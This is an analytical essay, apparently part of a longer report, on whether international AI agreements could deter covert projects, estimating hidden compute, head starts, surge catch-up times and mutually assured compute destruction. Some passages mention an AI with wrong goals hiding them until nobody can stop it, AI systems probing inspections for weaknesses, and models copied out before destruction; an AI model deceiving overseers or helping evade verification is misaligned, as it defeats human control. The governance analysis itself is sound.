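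MIRI's draft restricts both compute and research. Plan A mainly restricts algorithms, because better algorithms, unlike data centres, can spread to a covert project. It lets monitored compute keep growing from the scenario's global total of roughly 200 million H100e at the start of 2029. Plan A also makes all AI research public, which would give cheaters access to any new method, so it relies on researchers finding few new methods.

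In the discussion that followed the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader proposed the reverse, restricting the supply of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly. He thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, and the respondent accepted that the variant was competitive with Plan A. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) reports a related worry from the researcher Tom Davidson that a large stock of compute could fuel a sudden race if the deal collapsed.

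### How much compute a cheater could hide

The AI Futures Project's main estimate is that China could acquire 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (80 per cent interval) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States carries out the plan competently.

Most figures that seem to conflict with this one are consistent with it once converted to the same scale. The table uses the scenario's world total of 200 million H100e.

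| Figure | Share of world AI compute | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the 80 per cent interval | 0.1% | 200,000 |
| Covert project in one branch of the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Median that readers of the plan have quoted | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| High end of the interval | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
| Chips left untraced, according to Astral Codex Ten | 1.5% | 3 million |

The 1.5 per cent is close to the top of the interval, so it is better read as a cautious upper figure than as the expected amount. According to a reply from the project, the median of 1.5 million does not allow for the chance of detection, which may be why the branch gives the cheater only a third as much. Rodriguez and Cox's statement that about 99 per cent of AI compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare is a different measure, because the other 1 per cent includes chips in universities and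 small companies that nobody is hiding.

Smuggling estimates provide a rough check on Plan A's interval. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites a world total of 20 million H100e, so smuggled chips would be about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute, more than twice the top of the interval.

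The comparison is somewhat unfair to the plan, because the smugglers had to get past export controls but did not have to hide the chips from inspectors who could demand to see every large data centre. Even so, Plan A's low percentages depend on governments enforcing the rules much better than they have so far. If the United States began tracing chips only when the deal was signed, a higher percentage would be more realistic.

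A quarter of one per cent of the world total is still a large amount of computing power. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, assume that a large training run lasts 100 days and uses chips at 40 per cent of their peak speed. On those assumptions, 500,000 H100e would perform about 3.4 × 10²⁷ operations, some 160 times GPT-4's training compute and more than eight times that of Grok 3, the largest known run when they wrote. The same chips would exceed the training limit in MIRI's draft in less than an hour.

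The hidden chips would also become more dangerous as algorithms improved. One reader of Plan A noted that if a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly as many as one H100, then 1.5 million H100e could in principle run more than a million human-level minds. Nobody knows how to write such a program, and estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously, but the plan depends most on how much a limited number of chips can do. *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, a commentary on the scenario, argues more mildly that after years of public algorithmic progress, a much smaller amount of compute might be enough.

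### How large a head start that would buy

Nobody has published an estimate of a covert project's head start, but the scenario provides enough information for a rough one. In the scenario, an open race produces superintelligence in 2030, one or two years after the date of the deal. A covert project on hidden chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage. Its average pace is therefore at most about a tenth to a fifth of the open race's.

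If the rival had stopped completely, as under MIRI's draft, a project that stayed hidden for two years would gain at most 2 to 5 months of open-race progress, and one that stayed hidden for five years would gain at most 6 to 12 months. Under Plan A, the permitted projects keep advancing with far more compute than the covert project, so it might have no lead when its rival found out. Its lead would grow mainly during the pauses, when the ceiling on permitted projects did not rise.

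China would also begin about half a year behind, and two years of covert work at a tenth of the normal pace would not close that gap. An American cheater would start with its lead intact. But the agreement itself might close the gap. Under Plan A, dozens of companies around the world are meant to catch up with the leaders, and MIRI's researchers concede that their treaty gives up the American lead.

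These numbers assume a steady pace, which is doubtful. A project short of compute would probably advance slowly at first and speed up if its AI systems began to do useful research. The Plan A forecasters think covert projects become much more worrying if the deal comes after an intelligence explosion has begun, because the hidden chips could then run automated researchers from the first day. Their scenario begins about a year before AI can take over programming from human engineers.

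The forecasters' estimate also covers only hidden chips. A state that secretly misused chips in its declared data centres would have many more available, but inspectors would be much more likely to notice.

The date of detection is even harder to estimate. The forecasters are very confident that no covert project could stay hidden until 2040, because they expect reliable lie detectors and better ways to verify what a data centre is doing. They think detection is very likely even without those inventions, but they are less sure. Larsen writes that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

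In the scenario, the AI Futures Project nevertheless gives a single estimate of the cheater's prospects, a less than 10 per cent chance that a covert project both stays undetected and advances fast enough. It concludes that such a project would not be worth attempting. By Iklé's reasoning, that conclusion also depends on how much the violator would lose if it failed. If the violator has a 10 per cent chance of escaping an effective response, cheating is worthwhile when the gain from success is more than nine times the loss from failure. A government might well value a decisive strategic advantage that highly, especially if it expected its rival to do no more than restore the earlier race.

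The estimate also assumes that a detected project fails. A project could still win if its rival discovered it late and responded slowly or weakly, so the cheater's chances could be a little higher than 10 per cent.

### How fast an American surge could go

The best public estimate of a surge is by Berg and Ho of Epoch AI. In November 2024 an advisory commission to Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence. Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run such a project could carry out by the end of 2027. They assumed the government would start the project, bring private companies' AI chips into it, and spend the same share of national income on it as it did on the Manhattan Project or Apollo at their peaks.

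At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP, a share equal to about $122 billion a year in 2025. NASA received 0.8 per cent at the peak of Apollo, equal to $244 billion. Berg and Ho assumed three years of spending at the higher rate, with a fifth going to things other than hardware and computing power per dollar improving by 30 per cent a year. The chips bought with that money could perform 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days.

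They then made a second estimate by projecting Nvidia's sales to American customers, which gave a national stock of about 27 million H100e and a training run of up to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their headline figure, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, lies between the two results and is about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute. On existing trends, a run of that size would happen near the end of the decade, so the project would reach it about two years early.

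The project gains time mostly by pooling chips that rival companies own, rather than by spending more. Berg and Ho point out that American companies were already on course to spend roughly an Apollo-sized sum on AI hardware. They estimate that pooling alone would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five, which would gain it about a year.

Several figures have moved since July 2025:

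| | Berg and Ho's assumption | Later figure | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending per year | $244 billion | $295 billion by three companies in 2025, including some non-AI items | An Apollo-sized budget adds little to what companies already spend |
| Growth in computing power per dollar | 30% a year | 49% a year | Run from the budget route rises to about 1.4 × 10²⁹ |
| Growth in energy efficiency | 40% a year | 34% a year | Slightly more power needed |
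| Growth of the largest training runs | 4 times a year | 5 times a year | Acceleration falls to about one year |

The three growth rates come from Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, an article collecting Epoch AI's measurements, published on an investors' website. The last row matters most. Grok 3 came out in February 2025, and the projected training run is 500 times larger than Grok 3's. The ordinary race would reach that size in about August 2029 at four-fold annual growth, or about December 2028 at five-fold. A project that reached it at the end of 2027 would be about 20 months early in the first case and 12 in the second.

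Accelerating training compute by two years between mid-2025 and the end of 2027 means fitting four and a half years of scaling into two and a half, which is 1.8 times the ordinary rate. Accelerating it by one year means scaling at 1.4 times the ordinary rate. Both figures cover only training compute, and AI progress also depends on better algorithms and many smaller experiments. Either surge would be much gentler than the American rearmament that followed North Korea's invasion of South Korea.

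### Electricity

Berg and Ho calculated that their 27 million H100e would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), more than New York City uses on average. They thought a government could obtain that much. Companies already planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired generation in 2027, which might cost about $8 billion, and the president could use the Defense Production Act to give the project priority. He could also requisition electricity from nearby plants for sites already under construction, which would take about 2 per cent of generating capacity in Texas or 6 per cent in Pennsylvania.

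The 7.4 GW estimate is probably too low. At the stated rate for an H100 server, 27 million H100s would draw about 38 GW with cooling. Newer chips are more efficient, but that explains only part of the difference. The rest seems to come from assuming that a chip running at 40 per cent of its peak speed draws 40 per cent of its full power. Chips in a training run draw much more than that, and dropping the assumption gives about 18 GW. Requisitioning that much would take about a tenth of the capacity in Texas, or more than a quarter in Pennsylvania. The project could avoid concentrating the load by spreading one run over several sites, but this would make the engineering harder.

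One planned private campus is now on the scale of the original figure. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee part of the financing for a site in Pike County, Ohio, that OpenAI will lease and that will have up to 8 GW for computing. *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) reports that the site will open in phases from 2028. Insider.gr's *Έως και 105 δισ. δολάρια για data center της OpenAI επενδύει* (in Greek) reports that the first 0.8 GW is due by 2028. If the best-financed company in the field expects to have only a tenth of the site running by then, a government starting from bare ground would probably need several years too, even with emergency powers.

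### Retained and dismantled compute

A responding state that had kept its chips would not have to start from nothing. The response delay depends mainly on how much of the industry survived the agreement.

| What the responding state still has | What it must do first | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in working data centres, and a trained staff | Lift the limits, move chips to training, run tests | Weeks to a few months |
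| Chips, but not enough buildings | Build and equip data centres | 4 to 16 months |
| Chip factories, but few chips | Manufacture a new stock | About 2 years |
| Neither chips nor factories | Rebuild the industry | A decade or more |

The first estimate has no direct precedent in AI. The closest parallel is from 1961, when the United States resumed nuclear testing in two weeks where it had a working site and in eight months where it did not. The second estimate comes from Berg and Ho, who note that xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months, when 16 months would normally have been very impressive. They also report that power plants above 3 GW have usually taken about five years to build, so buildings that lack electricity could take much longer to put to use.

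The third estimate follows from the industry's growth. To reach 200 million H100e by 2029, the world's stock would have to roughly double each year, so about half of it would be less than a year old. Factories running at that rate could replace the whole stock in two years. If the agreement had closed the factories, they could not, and the last row is MIRI's own estimate for that case.

Retained compute could matter more than new spending. Suppose the United States had kept three-quarters of the world's present 20 million H100e under monitoring. At Berg and Ho's efficiency, those 15 million could perform about 10²⁹ operations in 100 days, half of what their national project would achieve, without new buildings. That is thirty times the 500,000 H100e in Plan A's covert project. The government would have to take the chips from the businesses and households using them, and it could not put them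 all into one run because they are in many places. But even a tenth of them would be three times as many as the covert project had.

Experienced researchers may be harder to keep. Training a much larger model requires preliminary experiments and trial runs that must be done in sequence. Berg and Ho think this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more work than expected. Extra chips cannot shorten that sequence much, and inexperienced staff would lengthen it. After several years under MIRI's draft, few researchers would have built a large model recently. Plan A would keep researchers working on permitted models, much as the 1963 safeguards kept weapons scientists working on underground tests. The twelve-month notice of withdrawal in MIRI's draft would delay any state that respected it by another year.

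A war could also make these estimates wrong. Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, and Berg and Ho warn that a conflict there might cut off the supply just when the responding state most wanted it. In that case, the state could use almost no chips except those it had retained.

China would be in a far weaker position if it had to respond to an American covert project. ChinaTalk estimates that China has compute equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), or roughly an eighth of the world total. 80,000 Hours says the United States has about 16 times as much compute as China, which implies a smaller Chinese share. The smaller share may be closer to what China could use in a crisis, because ChinaTalk includes computing that Chinese companies rent through the cloud, and the US government could cut some of that off. China's six leading AI companies also earn only about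 a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

Retained compute helps the cheater as well. Once exposed, a Chinese covert project could also use the country's other chips. Even today's 2.8 million H100e is more than five times the 500,000 in Plan A's branch. An agreement that dismantled chips on both sides would remove that reserve but leave the compliant state with nothing to restart, and the hidden chips might then be the largest cluster in the world. Plan A tries to avoid both problems with its kill switches, but with these in place neither side could count on the chips it had added since the deal.

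## 2026: whether the surge would come in time, and what dangers it adds

In Plan A's scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100e would be doing AI research when the deal began. If the agreement collapsed and the responding state could use all of those research chips, it would have about 200 times the compute of a covert project with 500,000 H100e. Its research would be less than 200 times as fast, because research also depends on ideas and on experiments that take time.

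Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Tom Davidson, cites an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, 200 times the compute would make it about 40 times as fast. On a Lawfare podcast in August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, guessed that ten times the compute might only triple the speed, in which case 200 times would make it about 12 times as fast.

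### How long catching up would take

Suppose a cheater has a 12-month head start, measured at its own pace (L = 12, c = 1), over a rival that had stopped training completely (r = 0). If the rival kept its chips, restarted within a month (d = 1) and then worked 40 times as fast as the cheater (v = 40), by the catch-up formula it would overtake about 1.3 months after detection. If it had dismantled its chips, it might need 18 months to build new ones (d = 18) and reach only ten times the cheater's pace (v = 10). It would then overtake after about 21 months.

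These are illustrations, not forecasts, and the 18 months and the tenfold pace are assumptions. The table gives the months from detection to overtaking for other values.

| Pace after response (v) | Delay of 1 month | Delay of 3 months | Delay of 6 months | Delay of 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 25.5 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 8.0 | 21.3 |
| 12 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 20.7 |
| 40 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 6.5 | 18.8 |

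The delay matters far more than the pace. With a delay of 18 months, raising the rival's pace from 10 to 40 times the cheater's saves less than three months. At 10 times the cheater's pace, cutting the delay from 18 months to one saves 19 months. So it makes little difference here whether Davidson's figure or Kokotajlo's is right.

No single government would control all the research chips. Forethought puts the pre-deal shares at 80 per cent for the United States and 8 per cent for China. If each used half of its chips for research, the United States would be 11 to 35 times as fast as the covert project, and China 4 to 7 times as fast. With a one-month delay, China would need about three to six months to overtake an American covert project of the same size.

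If China cheated and turned its declared chips to forbidden training after exposure, the United States would still overtake it in two to three months. If the United States did the same, China would never catch up, because it could not match the American pace.

### When the cheater's progress compounds

An intelligence explosion would break the formula's assumption of a steady pace. One way to allow for this is to count the total time a project needs, however unevenly it advances. Suppose a covert project would take two years to reach superintelligence. A responding state that followed the same path 12 to 40 times as fast would need between two and a half and nine weeks once it started. If the state took a month to start, it could still finish first if it detected the covert project within about 21 months of that project's start.

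A state that needed 18 months to rebuild, and then worked ten times as fast as the cheater, would have to detect the project within about three and a half months. There would be little to detect by then. If the project's ability doubled every three months, it would have less than 1 per cent of its final ability at that point, compared with about half after 21 months.

These figures assume that the responding state's progress compounds too. It might not, for example if the government insisted that people check every step. Suppose the cheater is 12 months ahead when its pace begins to double every *h* months, while the surge runs at a constant pace *v*. The gap stops shrinking once the cheater's pace reaches *v*. For the surge to close the gap by then, it must begin no later than *s* months after the doubling starts, where

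s = (ln v)/g − (L + (v − 1)/g)/v, with g = (ln 2)/h.

If the cheater's pace doubles every three months, a surge at 40 times the cheater's original pace can catch up only if it begins within about 11 months of the start of the doubling, and a surge at 10 times only if it begins within about 5. A state that needs 18 months after detection to begin a surge at 10 times the original pace would have had to detect the project 13 months before the doubling started, which in this example is before the project existed. Even a surge that began in time would lead only temporarily unless its own progress also began to compound.

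A project on hidden chips would probably not compound that quickly. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo points out that anyone who thinks a tiny cluster could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the main projects to do it in a few months. He guesses that the main projects would need a few months to a year after fully automating AI research. Even if they needed only three months, the hidden cluster would need three to ten years. Inspectors would then have a long time to find it, but they would have much less time if the cheater secretly misused the large data centres it had declared.

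### The dry tinder objection

The chips that would let a responding state surge would also speed up anyone who broke the agreement. Davidson compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds enormous structures out of dry tinder to study and guide the fire. He admits the analogy is flawed.

Davidson reads Plan A's figures as implying that the world would have about 100 times as much compute in 2033 as in 2030, and another 100 times as much by 2040. The table shows how this growth would affect an intelligence explosion that would have lasted a year in 2030.

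| If the deal failed in | Growth in compute since 2030 | Duration at Davidson's rate | Duration at Kokotajlo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | about 15 days (25 times as fast) | about 41 days (9 times as fast) |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | about 14 hours (about 600 times as fast) | about 4.5 days (81 times as fast) |

Even the slower rate may be too fast, because researchers must run some experiments in sequence. If the unavoidable steps took two months in total, no amount of compute could make the explosion shorter than that.

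Extra compute would shorten the time the cheater needs, but not the time a government takes to notice, decide and act. Forethought gives Plan A's shares of compute for 2040 as 35 per cent for the United States and 20 per cent for China, which would make American research about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast as China's. If China then began a secret explosion on its declared chips that would last as long as the table's figures for 2040, the United States would have to begin its own within five hours to a day to finish first. A delay of one month would be far too long, even though it is short compared with the years a hidden cluster would need.

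Fear of such an event could itself start the race. Davidson notes that a project able to reach superintelligence within a week would tempt its rivals to go first. The number of possible first movers would also grow through the 2030s as more companies and countries acquired enough compute. They would not have to invent much, because Plan A lets companies research new algorithms if they publish them, while the member countries decide which ones are too dangerous to use. A cheater could immediately use all the banned methods, and so could the responding state, which would at least not have to rediscover them.

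The objection is weaker the more dangerous the world would be without Plan A. Davidson writes that if an intelligence explosion were already 99 per cent certain to kill everyone, a faster one could hardly be worse. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, Plan A could create the danger it was meant to avert.

It also depends on how long the deal would last. Astral Codex Ten argues that Plan A should not go too slowly, because the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. These cases are also a reason to worry about chips that accumulate for as long as the deal holds.

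### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A's safeguard against such a race is mutually assured compute destruction, under which the United States and China could each destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal. Kokotajlo proposes that new chips stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival country. He would also have the United States build its new data centres in Mongolia and China build its own in Canada, where the other side's forces could easily reach them. If those forces tried to seize a data centre, its owner would probably wreck the chips to prevent their capture.

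Afterwards each country would have only the compute it had when the deal began. Kokotajlo thinks this would be less likely to start a world war than missile strikes on data centres in Virginia. On the Lawfare podcast he called it a fail-safe, and said Plan A could work without it but would be riskier. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes it as a version of mutual assured AI malfunction, an earlier idea from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) that rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance.

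Davidson doubts that the two governments could detect a violation fast enough. If detection took several days, the cheater might already have finished, or it might have copied its models and methods out of the data centre before the governments destroyed the site. The cheater would then enter the race to rebuild with a decisive head start. Cheaters might also have millions of expert-level AI systems searching for weaknesses in the inspections. He proposes safeguards in all AI systems to stop them from helping anyone cheat.

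The destruction would have to be fast as well. A cheater could disable the kill switches in advance or send troops to defend its data centres. Forethought's critique suggests keeping each country's forces away from its own foreign sites. If a third power such as Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them, and China and Europe might instead cheat together.

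To help with detection, Kokotajlo proposes that under Plan A research data centres publish logs of their activity in real time, so that rival companies and foreign governments could spot a dangerous project quickly. Monthly inspections, by contrast, would give a cheater weeks to work undetected. A reader replying on Forethought's newsletter thought that good enough verification would solve most of the problems Davidson raises. But it would not solve the one that worries Davidson most, which is that a government might detect the violation, have the means to destroy the compute, and decide not to.

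### Why a government might prefer to race

In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops a country from launching its missiles. Under mutually assured compute destruction, the same fear could stop a country from punishing a cheater, because the cheater would destroy the punishing country's data centres in return. If the United States cheated, China could either destroy both sides' new compute or leave both intact and race.

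Destruction would do certain and immediate harm to Chinese citizens and companies. Davidson adds that the two countries would have to destroy chip factories and robots as well as data centres, because a cheater could use the factories and robots to rebuild very quickly. By the later 2030s that would mean destroying most of the physical economy. He points out that Nvidia's lobbying got the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger pressure against wrecking an economy.

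Destroying both sides' new compute would also hurt China's chances in the race. By 2040 China would have more than half as much compute as the United States. The destruction would leave each country with a protected reserve at the level it had before the deal, and China's reserve would be a tenth of the American one. The United States would therefore improve its position relative to China by destroying the new compute, which makes the threat more credible against a Chinese cheater than against an American one.

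Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be huge and considers this an advantage. He wants governments to destroy compute only to prevent something even worse, and to settle milder disputes through ordinary diplomacy. He also accepts that the threat might fail. In his example, a new American president favours AI, researchers have made real progress on safety, and companies claim they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments are only half convinced, but they will not ruin their economies over a danger that is probably not real, so the United States goes ahead despite their threat.

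He thinks even this would be better than the present race, because the world would have had several more years to prepare and the other governments would have judged the risk tolerable. The first point is reasonable, but the second is weaker, since a government might fail to act because of the cost or because its experts could not agree in time. Radar can show that a missile has been launched, but a training run could finish while specialists were still arguing about whether it was dangerous.

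Davidson suggests preventing hesitation by letting highly reliable AI systems bomb a cheater's data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy. American officials have misjudged a rival before, when they spent years preparing for a missile gap that did not exist.

A rival's reluctance to destroy compute should give a cheater little comfort. A government that will not ruin its own economy may be quite willing to race, because racing does it little harm at first and it might win. Davidson's argument therefore makes a surge more credible, though he presents it as a weakness of the plan.

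### A freeze on chips

Davidson, like the reader who proposed restricting chips instead of algorithms, leans towards a ban on new data centres and chip factories. If that deal failed, the parties could race only with their existing chips until they had built more, which takes time. Kokotajlo called this a very reasonable alternative. *additional research for plan a* accepts that limiting compute would address Davidson's concern and also be easier to enforce.

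A freeze would keep the existing chips rather than dismantle them. The race calculations for a hidden cluster used the chip stock at the start of the deal, so a freeze would leave the advantage from that stock intact. It would therefore preserve most of the surge without adding chips that could speed up an intelligence explosion.

The main drawback is that better algorithms could leak to a covert project, and nobody can uninvent them. The reader on Forethought's newsletter also objected that research is less predictable than chip supply, since somebody might discover a method that learns from much less data. Kokotajlo adds that safe AI may need more compute. Developers can monitor a model that reasons in readable text, for example, but it might need ten times the compute of one that reasons in a form people cannot read. Davidson replies that governments could always allow more chips later,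 but would find it very hard to make owners destroy valuable ones.

### The dangers of the surge itself

A surge that overtakes the cheater within weeks would leave almost no time for safety work. Kokotajlo thinks even a few months would be far too little time to make sure a superintelligence shared human values. A capable system with the wrong goals might hide them until nobody could stop it. He believes people in a race would more likely than not lose control of their AI systems. If they did, it would matter little which country had been ahead.

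The responding state would not always have to go at full speed. If it put only a tenth of the 100 million research chips into the race, it would still have 20 times the compute of the hidden cluster and work about four to eight times as fast. With a delay of one month, it would overtake the covert project in three to five months, and it could use the other chips for safety research. This would be sensible if the project were years from its goal. If the project were only weeks away, the responding state would be under the most pressure to skip tests.

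Other countries might also try to stop the surge. By Hendrycks and colleagues' reasoning, a state that suddenly devoted all its chips to building superintelligence would be making a bid for dominance that invites sabotage. Its rivals might not care that it was responding to someone else's violation. The cheater would have an obvious reason to attack, and states outside the dispute might join in out of fear.

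Readiness can also look like preparation to cheat. Davidson writes that a clever violator would undermine the inspections, secretly start an intelligence explosion and keep copying out the results. It would also prepare to defend its own data centres and to destroy its rival's as soon as it was discovered. A government that only wanted insurance might also fortify its data centres and rehearse a quick restart, and its rival could not easily tell the difference. The United States debated its safeguards openly in 1963, which probably helped, but a test explosion on a Pacific island was also much easier to detect than a training run.

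A cheater that expected a surge might, among other things, hurry, so that by the time anyone found the project it was too close to its goal for a surge to help. It would have to stay hidden until it had only a month or two left if its rival could restart in a month. But if the rival had dismantled its chips, the cheater could be discovered almost two years before finishing and still win.

The covert developer could also hide better by using a smaller cluster, but cutting it from 500,000 H100e to 100,000 would make the project two to three times slower. Attacking the rival's data centres on the day of detection might be more effective, since it could prevent the surge from starting. For this reason, Schelling's advice to scatter and duplicate the capacity to rearm would apply to retained compute.

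### Why a foreseen surge could still deter

The threat of a surge is more credible than most threats of punishment because the responding state would benefit from restarting training anyway. Sanctions hurt the country that imposes them, and destroying compute would hurt it far more.

Iklé thought mere restoration too weak to deter cheating. A surge gives the cheater more to lose, because its rival might reach superintelligence first. Even so, under the inequality that expresses his argument, leaders who valued victory three times as much as they feared defeat would cheat unless the chance of detection followed by an effective response was at least three in four.

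The link Kokotajlo describes between small and large clusters also strengthens deterrence against hidden projects. If a breakthrough let a government's secret cluster advance very quickly, a rival with the same breakthrough and far more chips would probably advance faster still. The government could more reasonably hope to gain an advantage if the rival could not discover or steal the method, or had given up its chips.

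The safety objection affects both sides. Fear of losing control of AI may make a government hesitate to surge, but it also gives a cheater more reason not to provoke a surge. Leaders who dismiss the danger will be harder to deter with the threat of a surge and will also find it easier to race.

The prospect of a surge can restrain a cheater only if the cheater expects it, and Soviet leaders do not seem to have expected Apollo when they launched Sputnik. To deter cheating, a state would have to show its rival beforehand that it had the chips, staff and authority to restart quickly. Even then, the threat of a surge would deter a hidden project with years to go much better than a sudden breakout in declared data centres, and it would do little to deter a cheater with more compute than its rival.
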